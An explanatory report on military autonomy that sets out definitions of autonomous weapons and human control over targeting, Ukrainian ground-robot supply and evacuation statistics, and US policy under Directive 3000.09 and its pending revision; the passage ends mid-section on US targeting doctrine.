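# Human moral judgement in military targeting as autonomy spreads through logistics and support

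## What do autonomy, support functions and human judgement in targeting mean?

Military autonomy is the use of machines that carry out military tasks without a person directing each step. Armed forces use it in supply, transport, maintenance, the evacuation of wounded soldiers and the analysis of intelligence, and for decades they have also used it in a few kinds of weapon. Most of the public argument is about the weapons, because a machine might kill someone whom no person chose. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people will keep choosing whom to attack as machines take over more of the surrounding work, and whether they should. Sometimes they disagree only because they mean different things by the same words.

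In an imagined operation, a brigade holds a river crossing. At dawn it sends a ground robot (an uncrewed ground vehicle) ten kilometres forward to deliver ammunition and water to a platoon and bring back a wounded soldier. An hour later a reconnaissance drone films enemy tanks on the road to the crossing, and the brigade asks for an air strike on them. The supply run is a support function, meaning military work other than applying force: supply, transport, casualty evacuation, maintenance, planning and handling information. The air strike is part of targeting, the process of finding, identifying, choosing, approving and striking targets and then assessing the result.

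### Autonomy belongs to a function

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function without further human input once someone has started it. On the open road, the ground robot follows a list of map coordinates and steers around shell holes, so its driving is autonomous. In a village, a soldier drives it from a distance with a video link and a hand controller. This is remote operation, and the driving is not autonomous even though the vehicle has no crew. Medics load the casualty by hand. Whether the robot is autonomous therefore depends on the function and the moment, and the same is true of aircraft and weapons.

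Ray, Forgey and Mathias (2020), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions*, separate three things that people conflate under the word "autonomy": the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine's decisions, and which functions run without a person. A vehicle can rank high on one and low on another. Avoiding shell holes is a hard computing problem with small moral stakes, while a tripwire that sets off a mine is a very simple mechanism that can kill.

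Automation differs from autonomy, though the two overlap. An automated process follows fixed rules that its designers wrote, so the same input gives the same output. The brigade's depot software is automated if it reorders shells whenever stock falls below two hundred. It is also autonomous in that one function if no clerk has to confirm the order. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, as A News pointed out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

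An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and a draft from the United Nations expert group on such weapons, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), both use nearly those words. The draft adds that a weapon still meets the definition if a human operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand. A remotely flown drone whose pilot picks the target and fires does not meet it. The practical difference, according to A News, is that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, or where.

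### From a sighting to a strike

American doctrine sorts military work into seven joint functions: command and control, intelligence, fires, movement and manoeuvre, protection, sustainment, and information. "Fires" is the use of weapons. Supply runs fall under sustainment, but support functions in the wider sense also include much of intelligence and information.

Targeting draws on all of these. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of the US targeting manual, sets out a cycle of six phases, some overlapping at times. The commander states objectives and guidance. Staff then study and rank possible targets, and analysts match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander then approves a list of targets and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and assessors judge the results. Logistics enters when forces are assigned,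 as planners and logistics staff collect data on munitions, the state of repair of equipment and the location of stockpiles. That data could include a count of the shells aboard the brigade's ground robot.

A bridge that the staff have known about for weeks goes through the cycle without time pressure, which is called deliberate targeting. The tanks on the road are a target of opportunity and call for dynamic targeting, which has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. At each step, a machine can transmit information, make a recommendation to a person, or act.

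| Step | What it involves | Machine only transmits | Machine recommends | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting a possible target | The drone relays video to an analyst | Software flags shapes that could be tanks | Software redirects the drone for a closer view |
| Fix | Locating and identifying it | The drone sends coordinates to headquarters | Software labels a shape "tank" for an analyst to confirm | The label enters the target record with no analyst's check |
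| Track | Keeping it under observation | The drone relays new positions | Software proposes which sensor should take over | The camera follows the tanks by itself |
| Target | Choosing a weapon, checking restrictions and risk, deciding | A network carries munitions data and the commander's decision | Software proposes an aircraft and a bomb, with an estimate of civilian harm | Software selects the target and commits a weapon to it |
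| Engage | Ordering and carrying out the strike | A radio link carries the order to the pilot | A display cues the pilot to the moment of release | The munition fires or homes in with no further command |
| Assess | Judging the result and the need for another strike | The drone relays pictures of the wreckage | Software estimates the damage and suggests a second strike | Software launches a second strike |

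A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. A weapon is autonomous only if a machine acts at both the "target" and "engage" steps, regardless of how much autonomy there is elsewhere in the chain. The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, times its own firing and homes in at the end, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. An air force could therefore automate most of the right-hand column and still correctly say that a human selected the target.

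### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when an action cannot happen until that person approves it. A human is on the loop when the machine can act without approval but the person can stop it, and out of the loop when the person cannot intervene. Suppose that software proposes a strike on a tank. If it waits for an officer's approval, the officer is in the loop. If the weapon will launch in thirty seconds unless the officer presses a stop button, the officer is on the loop. Once the munition has flown beyond radio range, everyone is out of the loop because no one can stop it.

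These labels describe how a weapon is used, so more than one can apply to the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system for defending bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which can meet more than one of the Pentagon's definitions depending on how its crew runs it. The labels also help describe a shift envisaged in US targeting doctrine, from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the unpublished revision of that doctrine from April 2026 says humans initiate actions in current systems, and envisages systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor.

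Human judgement in targeting is a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful and right in its circumstances, made with the knowledge, time and power to refuse. An officer who approves forty proposed strikes in ten minutes is in the loop but may be judging very little, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person can also exercise judgement without approving each burst of fire, as when a ship's captain studies the surrounding sea, confirms that no airliner is near and switches on an automatic gun.

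US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately vague, saying that the right level changes with the setting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff took a firmer position on strikes that could kill or injure civilians, writing that the decision to authorise them must not come solely from a mechanistic or numeric process.

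### Weapons that already find their own targets

Autonomous weapons predate modern AI. Michael Horowitz told Schneider in March 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that around 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons. The standard example of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun targets and shoots at them without a person approving each engagement. The software is mostly old-fashioned and deterministic.

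Horowitz's other example is the radar-guided missile, a "fire-and-forget" weapon. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance before its seeker turns on, detects a radar and guides the missile into it. No human supervises the missile after launch. Horowitz observed that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, but still thinks such weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War.

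Russian jamming often cuts the radio link to a Ukrainian attack drone in the last kilometre of its flight, so some newer drones carry image-recognition software that lets them finish the attack without the link. In some cases the software includes a library of permitted targets. Horowitz also described a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area) that could compare successive camera images with its training until it found a Russian tank.

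The usual definition of autonomous weapons therefore includes some old and mundane hardware, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, agrees in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that such weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships. It adds that this has generally happened where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision, and that militaries are now loosening those limits. Forty years of the Phalanx are good evidence that armed forces will let a machine select targets. But the Phalanx shoots at missiles, and almost nothing that moves in a village street is one, so its record is weak evidence about using autonomous weapons there.

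### How much one judgement can cover

A person can judge a single shot, such as one bomb dropped on one tank. A judgement can also cover a group that someone has identified, such as the column now on the road, or a whole class, such as any tank of a given model. Or it can cover an area and a period, as when a captain leaves the Phalanx switched on for the twenty minutes of a missile attack.

The U.S. Department of Defense separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether an operator has chosen a specific group of targets or only a class of them. A weapon that engages only a "particular formation of enemy tanks" chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is too general to count as a choice of target. The UN expert group had reached a similar distinction by September 2026. In an automatic United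 Nations transcript, its chair distinguishes a group of targets that the attackers themselves determined from a category within which the system determines what to strike.

The two bodies apply different tests, however. The chair said that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to engage, and includes fire-and-forget missiles if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Horowitz's radar-guided missile counts as semi-autonomous under this definition because of the pilot's procedures. It is much less clear how a test based only on capability would classify it.

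These distinctions are harder to apply when time passes between the commander's judgement and the strike. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander's judgement was about a formation that no longer exists, and Tan is unsure whether the swarm should be allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one. The river-crossing strike would raise the same problem if its munitions searched for targets themselves.

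Some targeting judgements become outdated faster than others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying soldiers, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The bus was a target only because of its use, whereas a tank is a military object by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A soldier can also stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering. A judgement about a class of targets over a period is still a human judgement, but its worth depends on how much can change between the judgement and the strike.

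### Who answers for a strike

Suppose the air strike kills a family in a farmhouse beside the road. *Moral responsibility* concerns who, if anyone, can fairly be blamed for the deaths. The pilot may not be blameworthy if the brigade's analysts supplied false information in good faith. *Legal liability* means that the law can impose punishment or require reparation, and it can fall on a state as well as a person. *Command responsibility* is a narrower legal doctrine that holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. *Accountability* is broader than either legal idea. It means having to explain an outcome to others and face consequences for it, through law, discipline or politics. The commander may have to explain the family's deaths to an inquiry even if no one committed a crime.

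The law of war places its obligations on states and individuals rather than machines, as ThePrint reported in March 2026 in its coverage of the UN talks. Horowitz held that US law requires human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. These rules establish who bears the duties, but they do not guarantee that a particular person can be found to have breached one. Ray and colleagues, all officers in the American reserve forces, saw a clear chain of accountability from the person who pulls a trigger to the commander who ordered the attack, but thought it much harder to trace for autonomous weapons. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to be to blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

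### The forecast

*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reported American commanders' repeated assurances that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers on strikes. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Together with the expectation that machines will take on more supply, evacuation, maintenance and analysis, these assurances amount to a forecast that autonomy will expand in support functions while people will still exercise judgement in targeting.

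How bold that forecast is depends on how much a single human judgement can cover. If one decision can cover a class of targets, an area and an hour, the Phalanx already meets the requirement, and so would many weapons that alarm the ICRC. The forecast is already false if a person must judge every engagement, because navies gave that up in the 1980s. The version worth testing falls between these and concerns attacks in places where civilians live and facts change quickly.

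The forecast is about what armed forces will do, not whether it is right. A military might keep people in targeting only because its software still mistakes tractors for tanks, and remove them once the software improves.

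## How far has autonomy spread in military logistics and support?

The first half of the forecast, that autonomy will expand in support functions, is easiest to test in Ukraine. Ground robots there now carry much of the ammunition, food and water over the last few kilometres to the front. Most still have a human driver, who steers by video link from cover some distance away. Supply has therefore become uncrewed much faster than it has become autonomous, and people often cite figures for uncrewed vehicles as if they measured autonomy.

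### Ukraine's count of robot missions

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). In January they completed 7,511. Ordinary trucks and ambulances can seldom enter what soldiers call the kill zone, a strip behind the front made dangerous by small Russian attack drones that pilots steer by video.

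The count comes from a reward scheme. Units plan each run in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield-management software. If the run succeeds and passes verification, Delta credits the unit with "e-points" to spend on drones, robots and jamming equipment in an online marketplace. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set the reward for evacuating one wounded person at 70 to 120 points, depending on the difficulty (*DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*). In the first half of 2026, troops used points to order almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots, according to the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

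Units therefore have a reason to log runs they might once have left unreported, and the number of units in the figures has risen quickly. The mission count for November 2025 comes from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026), and the monthly totals for 2026 come from the ministry's *Robots at work* (2026). The unit counts come from the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) and Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

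| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 67 | 44 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

The average unit ran no more missions in May than in January, so nearly all the growth came from additional units. Some had just acquired robots. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* describes soldiers whose units were receiving robots for the first time and who had little idea how to use them. Other units may have already had robots and only begun to report their missions. Missions then more than doubled between May and October, so either many more units joined or the existing ones ran many more missions.

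The scheme also rewards only completed missions, so a robot that a drone destroys on the way out earns nothing and is not counted. Losses are heavy, and Bidochko reports that the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. The number of attempts must therefore exceed the 31,398 recorded arrivals by some unknown amount.

A unit might also split one load into several to collect more points, but there is little sign of that in the average load. Kohanets writes in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that officers of the corps reported 18,000 missions and 4,500 tons of cargo in a year. That is an average of 250 kilograms a mission, in the middle of the 200 to 300 kilograms that the ministry gives as a normal load. This is weak evidence, because supply runs earned no points for about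 the first half of that year.

Purchases are a better measure of the expansion. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The state then contracted for more than 22,000 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Glavcom's *Чи врятує робот пораненого?* (2026). The expansion is real, even if better record-keeping accounts for part of the fourfold rise since January.

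### The brigade with the most robots

Bidochko reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion dedicated to ground robots. About 95 per cent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 per cent are combat. Its monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's tonnage is exceptional. Interfax-Ukraine's *Syrsky* (2025) reported in November 2025 that, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, robots had delivered nearly 300 tons to all his units the previous month. Three months later the brigade alone was delivering as much. Either deliveries grew very fast that winter or the two counts cover different cargo, since Syrskyi spoke of "provisions". The brigade also belongs to the Third Army Corps, whose deputy chief of staff claims that half of the Ukrainian forces' ground robots fight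 with the corps.

The 128th Heavy Mechanised Brigade in the south is a more ordinary case. Its robot squad began work in spring 2026. Its commander told Radio Svoboda, in *Дрони рятують життя солдатів*, that the squad had run about 40 missions in the past month, mostly supply. At normal loads, that amounts to around ten tons of cargo. The mix of tasks seems much the same everywhere. The Khartiia corps, which staged Ukraine's first all-robot assault in late 2024, also told Bidochko that logistics remains its robots' most important role.

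Russia also uses ground robots. Ukraine's defence ministry said its drones had hit 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Bidochko considers the Russian programme real but much smaller in volume than Ukraine's.

### All of the evacuations, or 0.3 per cent of them

The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026), Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command says that robots carry out 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. Both claims can be true because the brigade is counting only its own evacuations from the battlefield.

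The brigade is one of the best equipped in the army, while Plis is describing the whole front, where most casualties still leave on foot, by car, by quad bike or in armoured vehicles. The brigade's figure includes the dead as well as the wounded, and it covers only the trip out of the kill zone, because a robot normally hands its passenger to a crewed vehicle at the edge. An evacuation crew of the 128th Brigade described one such handover. They damaged a wheel on their first attempt to reach two wounded men and turned back, then lost three wheels to mines on the second. On the third, a robot brought the men about three kilometres out to them. The robot made the rescue possible, but a medical service could reasonably record it as an evacuation by armoured vehicle.

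Plis's percentage still looks low. The Third Army Corps says its own robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers in a year. If those were at most 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations, Ukraine carried out at least 200,000 over a similar period. That total is more plausible if it counts each leg of a casualty's journey separately or includes the sick. The robots' share of evacuations from the most dangerous positions is therefore probably well above 0.3 per cent, though far below the 3rd Assault Brigade's 100 per cent.

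Evacuation is a small part of what the robots do. Delta began tracking their work in December 2025, and the ministry soon verified about 4,300 supply missions and 60 evacuations. National Guard robots moved almost 1,500 tons of cargo and evacuated just over a hundred wounded in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Auto24's *Сколько жизней спасли наземные роботы на службе гвардейцев* (2026).

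### Uncrewed, and mostly not autonomous

Operators still drive most of these robots from a distance and need an unbroken control link to do so, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out. Bidochko writes that most of the systems sold as autonomous only follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles, while operators still make the important decisions. The chief executive of Ark Robotics told her that no more than 1 per cent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

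The 1 per cent is an informed guess. Ark builds technology for running thousands of drones at once, Resilience Media reported, so it has an interest in showing how much remains to be automated. The estimate is not specific to ground robots, and it depends heavily on how "truly" is defined. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, call a ground vehicle autonomous if it can perform some or all of its operations without direct human input. A robot that stops by itself at the edge of a ditch would meet that definition, and far more than 1 per cent of the fleet might too. Autonomy in Ukrainian supply is probably common for small functions and rare for driving a whole route.

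The best example of AI driving nearly a whole route dates from autumn 2026. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports that the Lava regiment, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions, with AI driving all but 1.4 kilometres. Another robot had already travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot navigated by that model and used cameras to pick out the road, its edges and any obstacles. An operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres and could also change the route and set speeds for different stretches.

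Later accounts exaggerated this. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) says the robot covered nearly 20 kilometres "without operator intervention", which the regiment never claimed. The robot drove autonomously for 93 per cent of the way, with the operator on the loop. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and hopes that one dispatcher will eventually supervise several robots. This was a single run on a road that a machine had just measured, and shelling can change a road overnight. It is still better evidence that autonomous driving can work under fire than any demonstration on a test range.

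Driving is also only one part of a supply run. According to Bidochko, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute still lists routing, loading and unloading among the jobs to automate in the near term. Robot missions don't show how far autonomy has spread in maintenance or supply planning, which happen in depots and headquarters.

### American contracts and prototypes

In contrast to Ukraine, the US Army has aimed for autonomy from the start of its programmes, but it has so far given soldiers few machines.

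Cargo drones are the furthest along. On 20 March 2026 the U.S. Army awarded SURVICE Engineering a production contract for the Joint Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems, or JTAARS (U.S. Army, *PM UAS awards production contract for Joint Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems*, 2026). The drones are meant to fly supplies to scattered units so that fewer convoys have to use the roads. Even so, the Army describes the first deployment as a chance for soldiers to experiment.

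Self-driving heavy trucks have taken much longer. The Army began fitting robotic kits to its trucks in 2017 so that several could follow a lead truck with a human driver. A later project to retrofit 41 trucks grew into the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics over Forterra to supply the driving system. It wants a unit to have prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027 (about spring 2027), according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

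Two newer programmes are for vehicles that work closer to the enemy. Project Sustainment is for medium-sized vehicles that bring supplies close to the front line but not right up to it. By August 2026 the Army had given five firms 18-month contracts for it, and trials with operational units were expected in the first three months of 2027, according to *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT* (Molinelli, 2026). Infantry Last Tactical Mile is for smaller machines that go the rest of the way and can bring casualties back. The Army named six vendors for it on 11 August 2026. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that a unit will assess the prototypes in early 2027, before the Army decides on production.

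These dates are plans, and the Army has a poor record of carrying out its plans for robots. It paused its Robotic Combat Vehicle in May 2025, two months after choosing a winner, because the programme was too expensive and too focused on hardware. Bidochko reports that when the Army presented its new office for autonomy in Detroit, someone with years of experience in the field asked whether this was just another reset. So far, the American evidence supports little more than a forecast that the Army will try to automate supply.

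Ukraine's experience may not apply to an American force overseas. Ukraine's front has barely moved, and its robots travel back and forth along the same routes from workshops a short drive away. An American force would have to bring spare parts, repair teams and communications along with its robots.

### Why supply came first

According to Bidochko, ground robots do best on repeatable missions with known routes and bounded decisions. On a supply run, someone has already decided the destination and the cargo, so the driver, human or machine, has to find the road and detect obstacles. A mistake usually leaves the robot stuck in a ditch, where it can be recovered. A strike on a person depends on who that person is and what they are doing, and a mistake about either can't be undone. Bidochko's list of suitable missions also includes minelaying, where the driving is just as routine but the cargo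 is a weapon.

The strongest reason to use robots for supply is that soldiers die on supply runs. Some have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions, in view of drones for much of the way. In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. That figure comes from a model rather than a count of casualties, but robots almost certainly reduce losses by keeping people out of the kill zone. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so sparing each porter matters more than it would to a larger army.

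Ground robots are relatively cheap to replace, and commanders can keep sending them after losses that would rule out sending more human crews. Most Ukrainian models cost between about $1,000 and $64,000, according to Associated Press figures in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. When one soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, his comrades sent seven robots, one after another, to fetch him. The Russians destroyed the first six, and the seventh brought him back alive.

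Military logistics can also use technology developed for civilian industry. Luber and Navas found that companies that build self-driving highway trucks have adapted the same core software to military vehicles. Energy companies already run driverless haul trucks around the clock on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Software that decides whether a person is a soldier has no comparable civilian market.

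These are all practical reasons for starting with supply, and most of them could weaken. None establishes a principle that machines may drive but must not choose targets. Saving soldiers' lives is also a reason to automate attacks, since attacking is at least as dangerous as carrying water. The fact that autonomy came to logistics first is therefore poor evidence that it will stop there.

### Mud, jamming and the operator's attention

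Ground robots have to cross craters, clay and ruins that a drone can fly over, and a model that copes with streets may get stuck in dense woodland. Self-driving software has particular trouble in these conditions because dust, smoke, rain and mud degrade cameras and lidar. Lidar and radar also emit signals that may reveal a robot to the enemy. Luber and Navas add that training data from real battlefields is scarce, which makes the software unreliable in rare situations such as a half-buried bomb or a wounded soldier lying in the road. They want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles that lack autonomy, so they have little reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

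Distance makes jamming worse. Designers built many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone. Operators switch between radio, the Starlink satellite network, fibre-optic cable and relay drones to stay connected. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use. A robot that loses its video link may stop on an open road. Ukraine therefore has a strong motive to let robots continue without an operator, as it does with attack drones in their last kilometre, and its current priorities include navigation without satellite positioning or a control link.

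People's attention may be the scarcest resource. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one Ukrainian unit used a single Termit, a common tracked robot, for 18 supply runs in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move. That is almost five hours a run, and under remote operation somebody has to drive throughout. If AI handled 93 per cent of the driving, as on the Lava regiment's route, a person would drive for about twenty minutes per run. The operator would still have to watch for drones and mines, so less attention would be saved than the driving time suggests unless one person could safely watch several robots.

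At present, each additional machine generally needs another operator, and sometimes more than one. Luber and Navas describe a "one robot, two soldiers" problem from field experiments, in which a robot takes more human effort to run than it replaces. Ukraine accepts this because the operator works from cover. Its robots have done far more to move soldiers out of danger than to reduce the number needed for supply.

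### When a delivery goes wrong

A robot's failure has minor consequences only while it is empty or carrying boxes. Ihor Lutsenko, a soldier and former member of parliament, explained in LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026) that a typical evacuation robot manages 7 to 10 kilometres an hour at best, so a rescue can last many hours. Drones have hit robots bringing back wounded soldiers, and some of the wounded refuse to get on. Lutsenko thinks that today's robots suit the recovery of bodies, and that units use them for the living out of desperation.

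Design also affects the passenger's safety. The Maul, a fast model, encloses its passenger in a capsule that stops shell fragments, but if the link drops, the passenger cannot take over the controls and may struggle to climb out. The slower Termit carries its passenger in an open cradle, which is easier to get out of but makes the passenger easier to hit.

A soldier who rides for hours with a tourniquet high on the thigh may lose the whole leg, whereas a medic in an armoured ambulance could loosen or move the tourniquet on the way. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Децифит медицинских бронемашин на фронте достиг 80%*, the chief medical officer of the Khartiia corps estimated in August 2026 that units had only a fifth of the armoured ambulances they needed, in a year when the state ordered tens of thousands of robots and signed almost no new contracts for armoured vehicles. Robots that carry the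 wounded for the first part of the journey do less good if there is no ambulance to take them the rest of the way.

Scheduling can also cause deaths. Robots often take ammunition and water forward and collect the wounded on the way back, and Plis says that a casualty may wait several days for such a trip. Whoever plans the deliveries therefore decides how long an injured soldier lies in a dugout. If software took over the planning, it would also take over this decision, which affects who is likely to live, even though people don't generally think of logistics as targeting.

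## Are targeting decisions likely to stay with humans?

US rules do not require a human to make the decision to attack, although American officials repeatedly say that one always will. US policy allows a weapon to select its targets if senior officials approve the weapon first, and in autumn 2026 the US Army ordered more autonomy in supply and in firepower at the same time. The second half of the forecast, that people will keep exercising judgement in targeting, therefore depends largely on choices that officials could reverse and on the limits of software that will probably improve.

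### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The standard does not require manual control, so a commander could meet it without seeing the target.

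The directive's technical requirements are more definite. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. These requirements may restrain designers more than the phrase about judgement does, because tests can detect a weapon straying outside its area but can't establish that a level of judgement is appropriate.

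An autonomous weapon must also pass senior review twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, intended targets or place of use change enough.

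The directive exempts all semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone by shooting at equipment rather than people. This second exemption doesn't cover weapons that select people as targets, but the directive doesn't ban them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms.

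Outsiders can't easily tell how much the review restrains anyone. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That may be because no one had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or because the prospect of review had deterred proposals. Congress has since demanded an annual report on approvals and deployments, and notice of any waiver. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the US does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed that reading.

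### A revision with no public text

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. Federal law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and to explain the reasons.

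The memorandum gives some idea of where policy is heading. Trump told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to deploying AI rapidly. He also required the systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could do that, so the requirement would not oblige anyone to approve an attack in advance.

Critics in the Senate objected to the haste. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that the US could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after an accident involving civilians or allied troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An adversary might cause such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded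 weapon. These military reasons for caution would carry weight with officers who have no moral objection to autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. This claim was probably premature, because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on 26 March, and American diplomats defended the same wording in Geneva that month.

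Congress may write the standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would do so. The draft would require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and that the system records how it selects targets. A strict reading of the requirement to allow intervention would rule out a munition that flies beyond radio range. The committee probably meant something looser, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It wanted an outright ban on AI only for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the final text is uncertain.

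### "Always in the loop"

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It goes beyond the directive, which permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, by suggesting that the US may need them. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's account of the document, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

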